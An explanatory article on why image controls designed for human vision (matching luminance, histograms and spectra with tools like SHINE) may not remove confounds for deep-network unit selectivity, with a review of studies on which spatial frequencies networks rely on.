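# Which image statistics count as low-level for a deep network rather than for human vision

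## What is a contrast design, and why must its images be matched?

A deep neural network for vision takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, and many thousands of small computing elements, called units, turn those numbers step by step into an answer such as "cat". To find out what a single unit does, researchers often borrow a method from brain science. They show the network two kinds of pictures and compare the unit's responses. A unit that responds more strongly to photographs of faces than to photographs of houses may detect faces. But if the face photographs are also brighter, because they were taken in a well-lit studio, a unit that only adds up the light in a picture would give the same result.

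A contrast design compares a unit's responses to two or more sets of images that should differ only in the property of interest. Real photographs never differ in only one respect, so experimenters try to make the sets equal in the others. Vision scientists customarily equate brightness, contrast, and how coarse or fine the detail is. They chose these properties with human observers in mind. Whether the same properties are the right ones to equate for a network is a separate question, and the evidence is scattered across several literatures.

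The best-known contrast in brain science comes from Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997), in *The Fusiform Face Area*. They scanned 15 people and found in 12 of them an area of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to assorted objects. In five people, they also compared the area's responses to intact and scrambled faces, and to faces and houses, because each new comparison rules out some explanations that the first leaves open. Researchers have since applied the method to networks. *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019) scores model units on their selectivity for faces over other objects. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a search for number-selective units that uses two control sets of images. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep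 Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) uses such contrasts to identify the most face-selective tenth of a network's units.

### Units, filters and layers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels reaches a network as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a rectifier (the rectified linear unit, or ReLU), which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The result is the unit's response, or activation.

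In a convolutional network, the weights form small grids called filters or kernels, and the network applies each filter at every position in the image. If a filter's weights are all equal and positive, it measures the overall brightness of the patch it covers. If the weights on the left are positive, those on the right are negative, and they sum to zero, the filter outputs zero on an evenly bright patch and responds strongly where a bright region meets a darker one to its right.

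The rectifier matters because, without it, the positive and negative outputs of that edge filter would roughly cancel when averaged over a striped shirt. Rectifying first removes the negative values, so the average rises with the number and strength of the edges. One layer and an average are therefore enough to measure how much detail of a certain size and orientation a picture contains, with no need to recognize the shirt.

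A layer is a set of units that work at the same stage, and its responses are the inputs to the next layer. Units in deeper layers depend on larger regions of the image and on more complicated combinations of earlier responses. (Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, cut the image into patches and combine information across them, but they also have units and layers.) Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large collection of images, often labeled by category. Any cue that predicts the label reduces the error, whether or not a person could see it.

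An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called an embedding. To test whether the embedding contains some piece of information, such as whether the picture shows a face, researchers freeze the network and train a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the network's activations with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. Probes also have the same weakness as contrasts. If the faces in the training set are brighter than the other images, a probe for faces can succeed by detecting brightness.

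### Selectivity, and how to compute it

Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one set of images than to another. The difference between the two average responses isn't enough by itself, since a gap of 3 means a lot for a unit whose responses hardly vary and little for one whose responses swing from 0 to 100. The usual remedy is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), which divides the gap by the typical spread:

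d' = (mean response to faces − mean response to houses) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. If three faces produce responses of 4, 6 and 8, and three houses produce responses of 1, 3 and 5, the means are 6 and 3, both standard deviations are 2, and d' is (6 − 3) / 2 = 1.5. If the responses to each category follow bell curves of equal width, then at a d' of 1.5 a random face produces a larger response than a random house about 86% of the time.

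Vinken, Sharma and Livingstone (2025), in *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses*, compared monkeys' neural responses to 26 photographs with prominent faces and 255 with no faces or animals. In primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, the mean d' was 0.15, too small to tell from zero. In four sets of electrodes in later regions that respond to faces, it ranged from 1.46 to 3.71. Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, applied a close variant of d' to network units, dividing by the plain average of the two spreads.

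### What a large d' cannot show

The three faces in the earlier example could have mean brightnesses of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the three houses 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Every response would then be exactly ten times the brightness of the picture. The unit would be measuring only brightness, yet its d' for faces would still be 1.5.

Brightness here is a confound: a property that differs between the image sets along with the property of interest and could explain the response. If we darken the faces until both sets have the same average brightness, the light meter's d' drops to zero, while the d' of a unit that detects faces in any lighting stays the same. Using three thousand photographs per category instead of three, from the same sources, would measure the d' of 1.5 more precisely but would not show what caused it. A d' of 3 would be no safer, because a stronger confound could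 produce it.

A little algebra shows what a confound needs in order to do harm. Suppose a unit's response is the sum of a part that depends on the category, a part that depends on brightness, and noise:

response = a·F + b·L + noise

where F is 1 for a face and 0 for a house, and L is brightness. The gap between the two mean responses is then a + b·ΔL, where ΔL is the difference in mean brightness between the sets. For the light meter, a is 0, b is 10 and ΔL is 0.3, which gives the gap of 3. Real units are not this simple, and other properties would each add a term of their own. Still, the product b·ΔL is the heart of the matter. Brightness misleads the experimenter only if the unit responds to it (b is not zero) and the sets differ in it on average (ΔL is not zero). A property that merely varies from picture to picture, by the same amount in both sets, adds to the spread and so lowers d'.

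In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the brain locations that respond most to a visual concept are responding to the concept itself. For 260 concepts, they used an image editor to remove the concept and keep the rest of the picture, and a model trained on real brain scans predicted the responses to the edited pictures. If a location still responded, something else in the picture was probably responsible. They also tested pictures of related concepts. Over 70% of the locations that ordinary methods had picked out failed these tests, though this figure does not transfer directly to network units. The rival cues were mostly things like background, pose and accompanying objects, and few were simple measurements like brightness.

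### Why vision scientists call some properties low-level

Luminance is the amount of light at each point of an image, and contrast is how far luminance varies around its average. Spatial frequency describes the scale of this variation. It is measured in cycles per image, the number of light-dark repetitions from one side to the other. Each repetition takes at least two pixels, one light and one dark, so an image 224 pixels wide can have at most 112 cycles.

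Vision scientists call these properties low-level because the early stages of the visual system respond to them before the viewer recognises anything. *Scene content is predominantly conveyed by high spatial frequencies* describes the standard view that vision begins with contrasts, colours, orientations and spatial frequencies, and that a scene's category becomes available only after further processing.

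The timing of brain signals is consistent with this. In *Early ERPs dissociate subjectively nonconscious low- and high-level face processing*, Bruchmann, Skutta and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity at the scalps of 40 people who saw faces, scrambled faces and plain ovals of the same average colour, each for 17 milliseconds. The scrambled faces kept the amplitude spectrum of the real faces (the strength of each spatial frequency) but not their phase (how those frequencies align), which carries most of the visible structure. Between 80 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, faces and scrambled faces produced equal signals, both larger than the signal for ovals. Between 130 and 170 milliseconds, faces produced a larger signal than scrambled faces or ovals.

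If the images aren't matched, the early signal can look like a response to faces. In a similar recording, *From upright to upside-down presentation* found a larger early signal for faces than for houses, but cautioned against giving this result much weight because the two sets of pictures differed in frequency content and luminosity. Some experimenters adjust the images first to avoid this problem. In *Different Cortical Dynamics in Face and Body Perception*, for example, the pictures of faces, bodies and houses had equal contrast, brightness and average luminance.

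The boundary between low-level and high-level properties is not sharp. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* cites evidence that brain regions selective for scenes also process simple features, and that signs of simple and categorical processing overlap in time. This evidence has led some researchers to doubt that the distinction is useful at all. Part of this problem goes away if a low-level statistic is defined as an image property that can be computed without recognising what the image shows. Mean brightness qualifies, and so do the average colour of the outermost row of pixels and the faint grid left by file compression. The number of such statistics is unlimited. The usual controls cover the few that matter to human vision, and which of the others should be controlled depends on the observer.

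### The argument in steps

The case against relying on human controls for networks has five steps, and some of them need no experiment.

1. If two sets of images differ in some property besides the one of interest, and the observer responds to that property, then it may explain a difference in response. This is logic, and it holds for people, monkeys and networks alike.
2. The standard controls equate properties that matter to human vision. This is a claim about what experimenters do, and their published methods can confirm it.
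3. Networks are different observers, and respond to some properties that human vision ignores or barely uses. This needs evidence for each property and, strictly, for each network.
4. Images matched for people may therefore still differ in something that affects the network. The "may" follows from steps 2 and 3. Whether two particular sets do differ is a question for measurement.
5. A unit's selectivity may therefore reflect that difference. Again the possibility follows, but to show it for a given unit someone has to remove the difference and compute d' again.

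In the equation above, step 3 is the claim that some b is nonzero for the network, step 4 that the corresponding ΔL is also nonzero, and step 5 that their product is large enough to matter compared with a. An experiment can establish one of these claims without addressing the others. For example, Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, point out that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can drastically alter a network's output. This is good evidence for the general form of step 3, but those changes were designed to fool the network, so it doesn't show that ordinary photographs of faces and houses differ in the same way.

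Sets of images can also differ because they came from different sources. Lu and colleagues took their faces from one collection and their places and tools from another, so any artifact of either collection would also distinguish the faces from the places and tools. A difference of the kind in step 4 is therefore plausible, but this doesn't show that any unit responded to it.

*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a cue that careful experimenters missed. Each image had a main outline made of three to nine straight lines, which was closed in one class and open in the other, with shorter groups of lines scattered around it as distraction. Both classes had a main outline so that their statistics would be similar. People got about 88% right, and a standard network trained on the task got 99.95%. The task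 seems to require following the outline all the way round, but a network trained to use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, far too small for that, still reached almost 90%. It used line ends. Within a patch, a short line with a loose end indicated an open outline, because the distracting lines were all too long to look like that.

So the images contained a local cue that their designers had overlooked, and at least one network could use it. The standard network probably relied on something else, since it coped well with a new set of distracting lines on which the patch-based network failed. But it did not simply have the human notion of a closed shape either, because its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed colour or width. Both networks were also trained on this task, which pushes a network towards any cue that works. A contrast design usually tests units in a network that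 was trained for something else, where an overlooked cue may have no effect.

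## What do the standard controls from vision science equalise, and what do they leave free?

Many vision scientists match their images with SHINE, a free toolbox for the programming environment MATLAB. *Controlling low-level image properties* (Willenbockel, Sadr and colleagues, 2010) introduced it for experiments that compare different things, such as faces and houses, and so can't show the same pictures in every condition. Other researchers had cited it more than 1,350 times by 2026, according to *The SHINIER the Better* (Salvas-Hébert, Dupuis-Roy and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Python successor called SHINIER. The original SHINE works on greyscale pictures, in which each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

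### Brightness and contrast

The mildest option equates the mean of the pixel values and their standard deviation, which serves as the measure of contrast. SHINE subtracts a picture's own mean m from every pixel, divides by the picture's own standard deviation s, and then imposes a shared standard deviation S and a shared mean M:

new value = (old value − m) / s × S + M

By default, M is the average of the pictures' means and S is the average of their standard deviations. If one picture has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and another has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 40, then M is 120 and S is 30. A pixel of 120 in the first picture is one standard deviation above that picture's mean, so it becomes 120 + 30 = 150.

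This makes every picture equal, which is stricter than making two sets equal on average. The stricter control is useful because a unit can respond differently to two sets even when their averages match. Suppose two houses both have a mean brightness of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two faces have 0.2 and 0.8. Both sets average 0.5, but a unit that responds only to mean brightness above 0.6 gives zero for both houses and a positive response for one of the faces. Once every picture has the same mean, no unit that depends only on the mean can separate the sets.

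The adjustment can also create a confound. Willenbockel and colleagues describe a bright object and a dark object on the same mid-grey background. Equating the mean luminance of the whole pictures darkens the first and lightens the second, so their backgrounds no longer match. The network can then use the difference as a cue anywhere in the background. To avoid this, SHINE has an option to adjust the foreground and background separately.

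### Histograms

A luminance histogram counts the pixels at each luminance value. Two images can have the same mean and standard deviation even if one has a few very bright pixels and the other a few very dark ones. Willenbockel and colleagues cite evidence that parts of the visual system respond to this skew, particularly when people judge surfaces, so SHINE can match the whole histogram.

Histogram matching sorts a picture's pixels from darkest to lightest, sorts the values of the target histogram in the same order, and gives the darkest pixel the darkest target value, the second darkest pixel the second darkest value, and so on. All the pictures then contain the same values in different arrangements, so any quantity we compute from each pixel on its own and then average, such as the share of pixels above 200, is equal across them.

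Exact histogram matching in SHINE can add speckle because it separates pixels of equal value at random. If a picture has two pixels of value 0 and the target has only one, for example, SHINE randomly chooses which pixel to change. In an extreme demonstration, Willenbockel and colleagues matched two uniform patches, one of value 100 and one of value 200, and both came out as a random speckle of half 100s and half 200s. Photographs show the same kind of speckle, but much less of it. *Exact Histogram Specification Optimized for Structural Similarity* notes that exact matching lowers visual quality and presents an algorithm, included in SHINE as an option, that repeatedly adjusts the result towards the structure of the original while keeping the histogram exact.

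### Amplitude spectra

Fourier analysis expresses a picture as a sum of gratings, which are patterns of evenly spaced light and dark bars. Each grating has a spatial frequency, an orientation, an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its bars fall). A greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixel values, which carry the same information as about 25,000 amplitudes and 25,000 phases.

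The function specMatch averages the amplitudes over all the pictures, then rebuilds each picture from these averages and its own phases. The rebuilt pictures tend to look cloudy, especially if the originals were as different as faces and cars. Bruchmann and colleagues did the opposite to make their scrambled faces, keeping the amplitudes and changing the phases.

Where that is a problem, Willenbockel and colleagues suggest a gentler function, sfMatch, which equates only the rotational average of the spectrum (the strength at each spatial frequency, averaged over all orientations). If the gratings at 10 cycles per image add up to 50 in a picture and to 100 in the target, sfMatch doubles every one of them. A house front with strong vertical and horizontal lines therefore stays stronger at those orientations than at others. specMatch fixes about 25,000 numbers per picture, while sfMatch fixes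 only a little over a hundred. After sfMatch, a unit that sums up vertical edges could still separate houses from faces. Willenbockel and colleagues mention a study that matched 45 pictures of faces, cars and chairs using the rotational average and histograms, which left orientation free to differ.

### Why the steps have to repeat

Changing the amplitudes changes the pixel values, so a histogram that was already matched no longer fits its target. Correcting the histogram then alters the amplitudes and, through the speckle, some of the phases. SHINE therefore alternates between matching the amplitudes and matching the histogram, and recalculates both targets each time.

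Willenbockel and colleagues ran 20 rounds of histogram and spectrum matching on a face and a car, and on two natural scenes. After every round, the property matched last was almost perfectly equal across the pair. The mismatch in the other property shrank, mostly within the first four rounds. They measured how much the pictures had changed with an index of structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. For the face and the car, the index fell from 0.76 after one round to 0.74 after twenty when each round began with the histogram, and from 0.80 to 0.78 when it began with the spectrum.

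The order in which the spectrum and the histogram are matched determines which of them keeps some error. SHINE matches the spectrum first by default, and SHINIER recommends the same order. This leaves a small difference in spatial frequency, which is harmless if the observer can't detect it, but a network might.

### What a matched spectrum fixes

The mathematics is easiest for a single row of N pixels, x_0 to x_(N−1). The Fourier transform compares the row with a wave that repeats k times across it:

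X_k = Σ x_n · e^(−2πikn/N)

The sum runs over all the pixels, and the exponential combines a cosine wave and a sine wave. X_k is a complex number. Its size |X_k| is the amplitude at k cycles, its angle is the phase, and |X_k|² is the power.

The autocorrelation describes how pixels at a distance d go together. We multiply every pixel by the pixel d places further on, starting again from the left when we run off the right-hand end, and add up the products:

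r_d = Σ x_n · x_(n+d)

A standard theorem links the two. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of the autocorrelation:

|X_k|² = Σ r_d · e^(−2πikd/N)

This follows from multiplying X_k by its complex conjugate, which gives a sum over all pairs of pixels. Each term depends only on the product of the two pixels and the distance between them. Adding up the products for pairs at the same distance gives r_d.

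So equating the amplitude spectrum equates second-order statistics, which are everything that can be learned from averages over pairs of pixels. Suppose we apply a filter at every position, wrapping round at the edges, then square its outputs and average them. Two pictures with the same spectrum give the same average for any filter, because the average depends only on the picture's autocorrelation. specMatch would therefore be a complete control for a layer of units that squared their filter outputs and averaged them.

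Units in most convolutional networks rectify instead, and their average output can depend on the image's Fourier phases, that is, on how the values of three or more pixels vary together. Neither the spectrum nor the histogram fixes these higher-order statistics.

### Two pictures that pass every check

Every row of one image repeats the pixel values 0, 1, 2, 3, so the image repeatedly brightens in small steps from left to right and then drops back to black. A second image repeats 3, 2, 1, 0 in every row, which makes it the mirror image of the first.

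Both pictures contain each value equally often, so their histograms are identical. Their autocorrelations over one period are also identical, at 14, 8, 6 and 8 for distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 pixels. Their amplitudes are therefore the same, at 6, 2.83, 2 and 2.83 for 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles per period, and only their phases differ. SHINE would change nothing in this pair, because each picture's histogram and amplitude spectrum already match the average of the two.

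Now take a unit that subtracts each pixel from the next one, subtracts a further 2, and rectifies:

response = ReLU(next pixel − this pixel − 2)

In the first picture the differences are 1, 1, 1 and, at the drop, −3. Subtracting 2 makes them all negative, so the unit never responds. In the second picture the differences are −1, −1, −1 and then +3, so the unit responds with 1 once in every period. If both pictures are 224 pixels wide and high, it responds at 12,544 positions in the second.

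Without the extra constant of 2, the unit's total response would be the same for both pictures, because the rectified differences would add up to 3 per period in each (three steps of 1, or one step of 3). The squared differences also add up to the same total, 12, as the theorem requires, but the cubed differences add up to −24 in one picture and +24 in the other. A filter, a constant and a rectifier are therefore enough to distinguish two pictures with the same histogram and spectrum, and the first layer of a convolutional network can contain all three.

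This proves that a gap exists, but not that it affects photographs of faces and houses. The two pictures are mirror images, and most collections of photographs probably have no strong left-right bias. They do have a vertical bias, because light usually comes from above. A unit of the same kind that processes the picture from top to bottom might respond more to a wall with ledges than to a cheek, but this would need to be measured.

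### Colour

The three numbers a network receives for each pixel usually represent red, green and blue, and luminance is a weighted sum of them. SHINIER's *Documentation* gives the weights for modern displays as roughly 0.21 for red, 0.72 for green and 0.07 for blue. Pure red at full strength therefore has the same luminance as a dark grey with 0.21 in each channel. A unit that subtracts green from red outputs 1 for the red and 0 for the grey, so it can still respond to colour when luminance is matched.

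*SHINE_color* (Dal Ben, 2023) extends the toolbox to colour pictures and video. Two of its several options separate brightness from colour, apply SHINE's operations to the brightness, and put the original colours back unchanged. One of these uses the HSV colour system, in which "value" stands in for luminance. Value is the largest of the red, green and blue channels, so pure blue and pure white have the same value even though white is far brighter to the eye and to any unit that adds up the channels.

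The other route, which Dal Ben prefers for amplitude spectra, matches the red, green and blue channels one at a time. It leaves the relation between the channels free. In one striped picture, for example, the red and green channels both run 1, 0, 1, 0 and blue is absent, so the stripes are yellow and black. In another, green runs 0, 1, 0, 1 instead, so the stripes are red and green. Each channel has the same histogram and amplitude spectrum in both pictures, yet the unit that subtracts green from red gives 0 everywhere in the first and responds at every red stripe in the second.

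By default, SHINIER changes only the luminance and keeps each pixel's hue and saturation. Sometimes no screen could display the new luminance with the old colour. SHINIER's *API Reference* explains that the program then, by default, fades the colours of that picture until a screen can display them. Because it does this picture by picture, it may fade a set of brightly coloured toys more than a set of faces. Another setting fades the whole collection by the same factor. According to the same reference, how far such repairs distort the original image statistics is still an open question.

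Converting the images to greyscale avoids all this, but a network trained on colour photographs is then tested on images unlike its training data.

### A person looks at a screen, a network reads numbers

Vision scientists often express spatial frequency in cycles per degree. A degree is a measure of how much of the field of view something takes up, and a picture 8 centimetres wide takes up 8 degrees when it is 57 centimetres from the eye. The conversion is simple:

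cycles per degree = cycles per image / width of the image in degrees

When a 224-pixel picture covers 8 degrees of the visual field, its finest detail, 112 cycles per image, comes to 14 cycles per degree. At twice the distance, the picture covers 4 degrees and the same detail comes to 28 cycles per degree. At eight times the original distance, about four and a half metres, it reaches 112 cycles per degree. Sharp eyes can resolve only 50 or 60, so the viewer sees a smooth patch. Experimenters therefore control the viewing distance, and if it is large enough they can ignore a mismatch in the finest detail.

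A network has no viewing distance, and its filters cover a fixed number of pixels. The closest equivalent to moving a picture is resizing it. If we shrink a photograph from 448 to 224 pixels wide, a filter three pixels wide spans twice as much of the scene. For a network, spatial frequency should therefore be measured in cycles per image or cycles per pixel. Experiments are needed to determine which of these frequencies a network uses.

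The screen causes a second difference. All of SHINE's functions except exact histogram matching assume that a screen's light output is proportional to the pixel value. This isn't true of ordinary screens, so Willenbockel and colleagues advise correcting the values afterwards with a suitable curve. By default, SHINIER converts the stored values to amounts of light, matches those, and converts back. This is right for someone looking at a screen, but it can undo the match for a network.

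A picture that is half black and half white gives off the same average light as a uniform grey with half the luminance of white. In the usual image format, black and white are stored as 0 and 1, but that grey is stored as about 0.73. The network therefore receives averages of 0.5 and 0.73, and a unit that adds up pixel values will respond differently to the two pictures. Greyscale pictures with exactly matched histograms stay matched after conversion to stored values, because the conversion changes equal values by equal amounts, but pictures matched only for mean or spectrum generally do not. Anyone matching pictures for a network should check the values it receives.

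### What the matching adds to the pictures

None of these procedures leaves a picture untouched. Like any other confound, an artefact does harm when it falls more heavily on one set.

The speckle from histogram matching is a good candidate. It appears only where many pixels share a value, as in the plain white background of a catalogue photograph, because the program has to break those ties at random. If the objects come from a catalogue and the faces from outdoor snapshots, the objects will have more speckle. SHINIER reduces the speckle by first using each pixel's neighbours to break ties, and by default adds noise only if that fails.

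Fourier matching has trouble at the edges. The transform treats a picture as one tile in an endless pattern, so that the right edge touches the next tile's left edge and the bottom touches the top. A landscape with a bright sky and dark ground has a sharp jump where two tiles meet, while an object on a white background has none. SHINIER warns that such jumps add high-frequency energy that isn't really in the scene, and that ripples can appear near the borders after the amplitudes change. The program can surround the picture with a mirrored copy of itself before the transform and crop it afterwards, which weakens the effect without removing it. This option is off by default. (Many networks also add values around the edges of a picture, for reasons of their own.)

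The rebuilt picture may also contain values below 0 or above 255, which ordinary image files cannot store. Clipping them to 0 and 255 changes the mean and contrast the experimenter had just equated. SHINE instead rescales all the pictures by the same amount to fit the range, because rescaling each one separately would destroy the match. One of its settings still allows some clipping. SHINIER's version of sfMatch also deletes frequencies above one cycle per two pixels. In a square picture this removes only the finest diagonal detail, but a network could in principle use its absence to tell processed pictures from unprocessed ones. Experimenters should therefore never match one set of pictures and leave the other unprocessed.

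Rounding also introduces errors, because the calculations produce fractions and image files normally store whole numbers. Most of these errors are tiny, but SHINIER points out a larger one that a careless programmer can make in Python. The usual conversion command turns 256 into 0, so a pixel one step too bright comes out black. SHINIER prevents this by limiting the values before converting them.

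Finally, pictures with identical histograms will seldom still match once they are saved as JPEGs, because JPEG compression discards some detail and changes pixel values throughout the picture. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this. Resizing or cropping the matched pictures to fit the network's input also disturbs the match.

### Choosing pictures instead of changing them

Some researchers try these controls and then decide not to alter their pictures. *You won't believe what this guy is doing with the potato* describes a set of 240 photographs of people using objects in sensible or absurd ways. The researchers tried the SHINE toolbox, noticed distortions, and kept the original photographs, using the toolbox only to measure brightness and contrast. Mean brightness was 146.1 for the sensible pictures and 145.8 for the absurd ones.

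Bainbridge and Oliva (2015) built a separate set of programs for this approach in *A toolbox and sample object perception data for equalization of natural images*. They selected four groups of 40 object photographs that did not differ in average colour, luminance, spatial frequency or the amount of white background. Selection adds no speckle or ripples, but it equates the groups only on average, so a unit that responds above a threshold could still respond differently to them. Also, "did not differ" usually means that a statistical test found no significant difference. With 40 pictures per group, such a test would miss a real difference of 0.4 standard deviations more often than not.

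The two approaches can be combined. Willenbockel and colleagues suggest starting from, say, 100 pictures in each category, picking the 40 whose spectra are most alike, and then matching those spectra exactly. SHINE then changes the pictures less and so damages them less.

### What the toolboxes were meant to do

SHINE shouldn't be faulted for leaving some properties free, because comparing faces with houses requires some differences between the pictures. Willenbockel and colleagues point out that if every low-level property were equal, the pictures would be identical. Two pictures with the same amplitudes and the same phases are the same picture. They chose to equate luminance and spatial frequency because they had evidence that early human vision responds to both, and they promised only to minimise potential confounds.

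Salvas-Hébert and colleagues call these controls essential for modern computer vision too. To support this, they trained two convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs. The first network's training pictures all had the same luminance histogram, while the second's had histograms skewed one way for cats and the other way for dogs. At test, half the pictures had each histogram, regardless of the animal. The first network got 77% right and the second got 50%, which is chance level.

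The second network had evidently learned the histogram and little else of use. This is good evidence that a network can come to rely mostly on a low-level statistic that predicts the label perfectly during training. But as with the outlines of Funke and colleagues, training rewarded use of the cue, so we can infer less about a contrast design. SHINE has also been able to remove this cue since 2010. The result is therefore a reason to match histograms for networks, but it provides no evidence about cues that the toolbox doesn't control.

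## Which spatial frequencies do networks use that people do not?

A difference in spatial frequency between faces and houses can mislead an experimenter only if the unit being tested responds to that difference. Vision scientists know a good deal about which frequencies people use. To learn which ones networks use, researchers have removed frequencies from images, masked frequencies with noise, and searched for the smallest image changes that make a network fail. These methods measure somewhat different things, so their results can seem to conflict.

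### The first experiments, 2017 to 2019

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked whether convolutional networks learn about objects or only about the surface statistics of their training pictures. They made two altered copies of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels wide, in ten categories. In one they deleted all frequencies above 11 cycles per image (the maximum along a row is 16). In the other they deleted a random tenth of the frequencies, the same ones in every picture. They judged from samples that the objects were still easy to recognise, but didn't test this on people.

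They then trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. These are the error rates of the deepest network, which had 200 layers:

| Training pictures | Unaltered test pictures | Fine detail deleted | Random tenth deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Fine detail deleted | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random tenth deleted | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

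The ordinary network made more than four times as many errors on pictures without fine detail. The network trained without this detail did almost as well on unaltered pictures as the ordinary one, so the coarser frequencies contain nearly everything the task requires. The ordinary network apparently depended on the finer ones anyway. The largest gap between two test sets was 28 percentage points, and a network with 92 layers had almost the same gap. Training on all three versions reduced the gap to about 2 points, which suggests that the dependence comes mostly from the training pictures.

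Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into a coarse part and a fine part that add up to the original. They show eight pictures in which a network recognised the fine part, which a person can hardly make out, but misclassified the coarse part, which looks almost identical to the original. They selected these eight, so we can't tell how common such cases are. In their other results, coarse detail was more useful to networks. Those trained only on coarse parts classified 62% to 77% of ordinary test pictures correctly, depending on the cutoff between coarse and fine. Those trained only on fine parts classified 9% to 20% correctly, when guessing would give 10%.

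Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, seem to have found the opposite. They severely filtered photographs from ImageNet, a collection of larger images in 1,000 categories, before both training and testing. One network correctly classified more than 50% of them from fine detail so faint that the researchers had to amplify it to make it visible in print. Another correctly classified more than 30% from pictures that looked like blobs of colour.

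The two studies used different pictures and cut-offs, but the difference in testing probably matters most. The networks of Wang and colleagues learned from fine detail alone and then had to classify ordinary pictures, whose much stronger coarse content was new to them. Yin and colleagues gave their networks the same kind of picture in training and at test. Their result shows that fine detail contains a lot of information about the category, but not that a network given the whole picture would use it. The same is true of the blobs of colour. In another of their experiments, a network that received nothing finer than about 22 cycles per image across or down still classified 70.8% of ImageNet images correctly, against 76.2% for an ordinary network.

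"High frequency" also means different things for different datasets. The finest grating that fits across a CIFAR-10 image has 16 cycles, which would be fairly coarse in an ImageNet photograph, where the limit is 112. When someone views the CIFAR-10 image at a width of 8 degrees, that grating has 2 cycles per degree, which people can easily see if the contrast is high enough. They ignore this detail because it is faint or because they don't need it.

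Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, didn't divide pictures by frequency at all. They started from adversarial examples, which are pictures with a change so small that people barely notice it but a network misclassifies the result. They describe a feature as any number computed from a picture. If the two categories have labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful when it goes with the label on average:

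average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

It is robust when this remains true after an adversary has made the worst permitted change δ to every picture:

average of the lowest possible y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A feature can be useful without being robust, and ordinary training rewards only usefulness. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that tested whether real photographs contain such features. The researchers took a picture of a dog, for example, chose another category at random, such as cat, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". They did this to a whole training set, so the labels looked wrong to any person and the visible content no longer predicted them. A new network trained on these pictures still classified ordinary test pictures with good accuracy.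 The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that occur in real cats.

This strongly supports the claim that networks respond to things people overlook (step 3 of the argument), but the definitions don't involve frequency. Yin and colleagues thought it likely that these brittle features are related to the faint high-frequency cues in their own work, but did not take the idea further. The features are also not wholly invisible to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a machine would give to most of the adversarial pictures they saw.

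### Masking one band at a time

None of these four studies measured which frequencies people use. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave people and networks the same test. They used critical-band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds noise within a narrow band of frequencies and measures how much it takes to spoil recognition. A little noise is enough if the observer depends on that band; otherwise, even strong noise does no harm.

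The researchers converted 1,100 ImageNet photographs to greyscale and lowered their contrast to 20% so that added noise wouldn't push pixels beyond black or white. They left some pictures free of noise and added noise to the others in one of seven frequency bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Each band was an octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower limit. The noise came in four strengths, the strongest eight times the weakest. Fourteen people and 76 pretrained networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 finer categories, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the fine categories within each broad one and took the broad category with the highest average as the network's answer.

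For each of the seven bands, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%. They fitted a bell curve, which they call the observer's channel, to the seven results and measured its width at half its height.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide and covered roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. Earlier studies had found a channel of about this width for letters and plain gratings, and Subramanian and colleagues were surprised to find it again for photographs of such varied objects. The networks' channels were all wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves in a vision transformer to 5.98. Subramanian and colleagues describe these channels as two to four times the human width, although by their figures the widest is almost six times as wide.

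Each octave doubles the frequency, so the difference is larger than it sounds. A channel 2.30 octaves wide spans a factor of about 5 in frequency, and one 5.98 octaves wide spans a factor of about 63. The centres of the seven bands span a factor of 64, so the widest channel covers nearly the whole tested range. The extra width lies on both sides of the human band, as noise both coarser and finer than that band disturbed the networks but did not affect people.

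The network with the widest spatial-frequency channel had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. Among networks that differed only in the amount of adversarial training, those with more of it had wider channels, although one might expect such training to make a network more like human vision because it discourages the use of brittle features.

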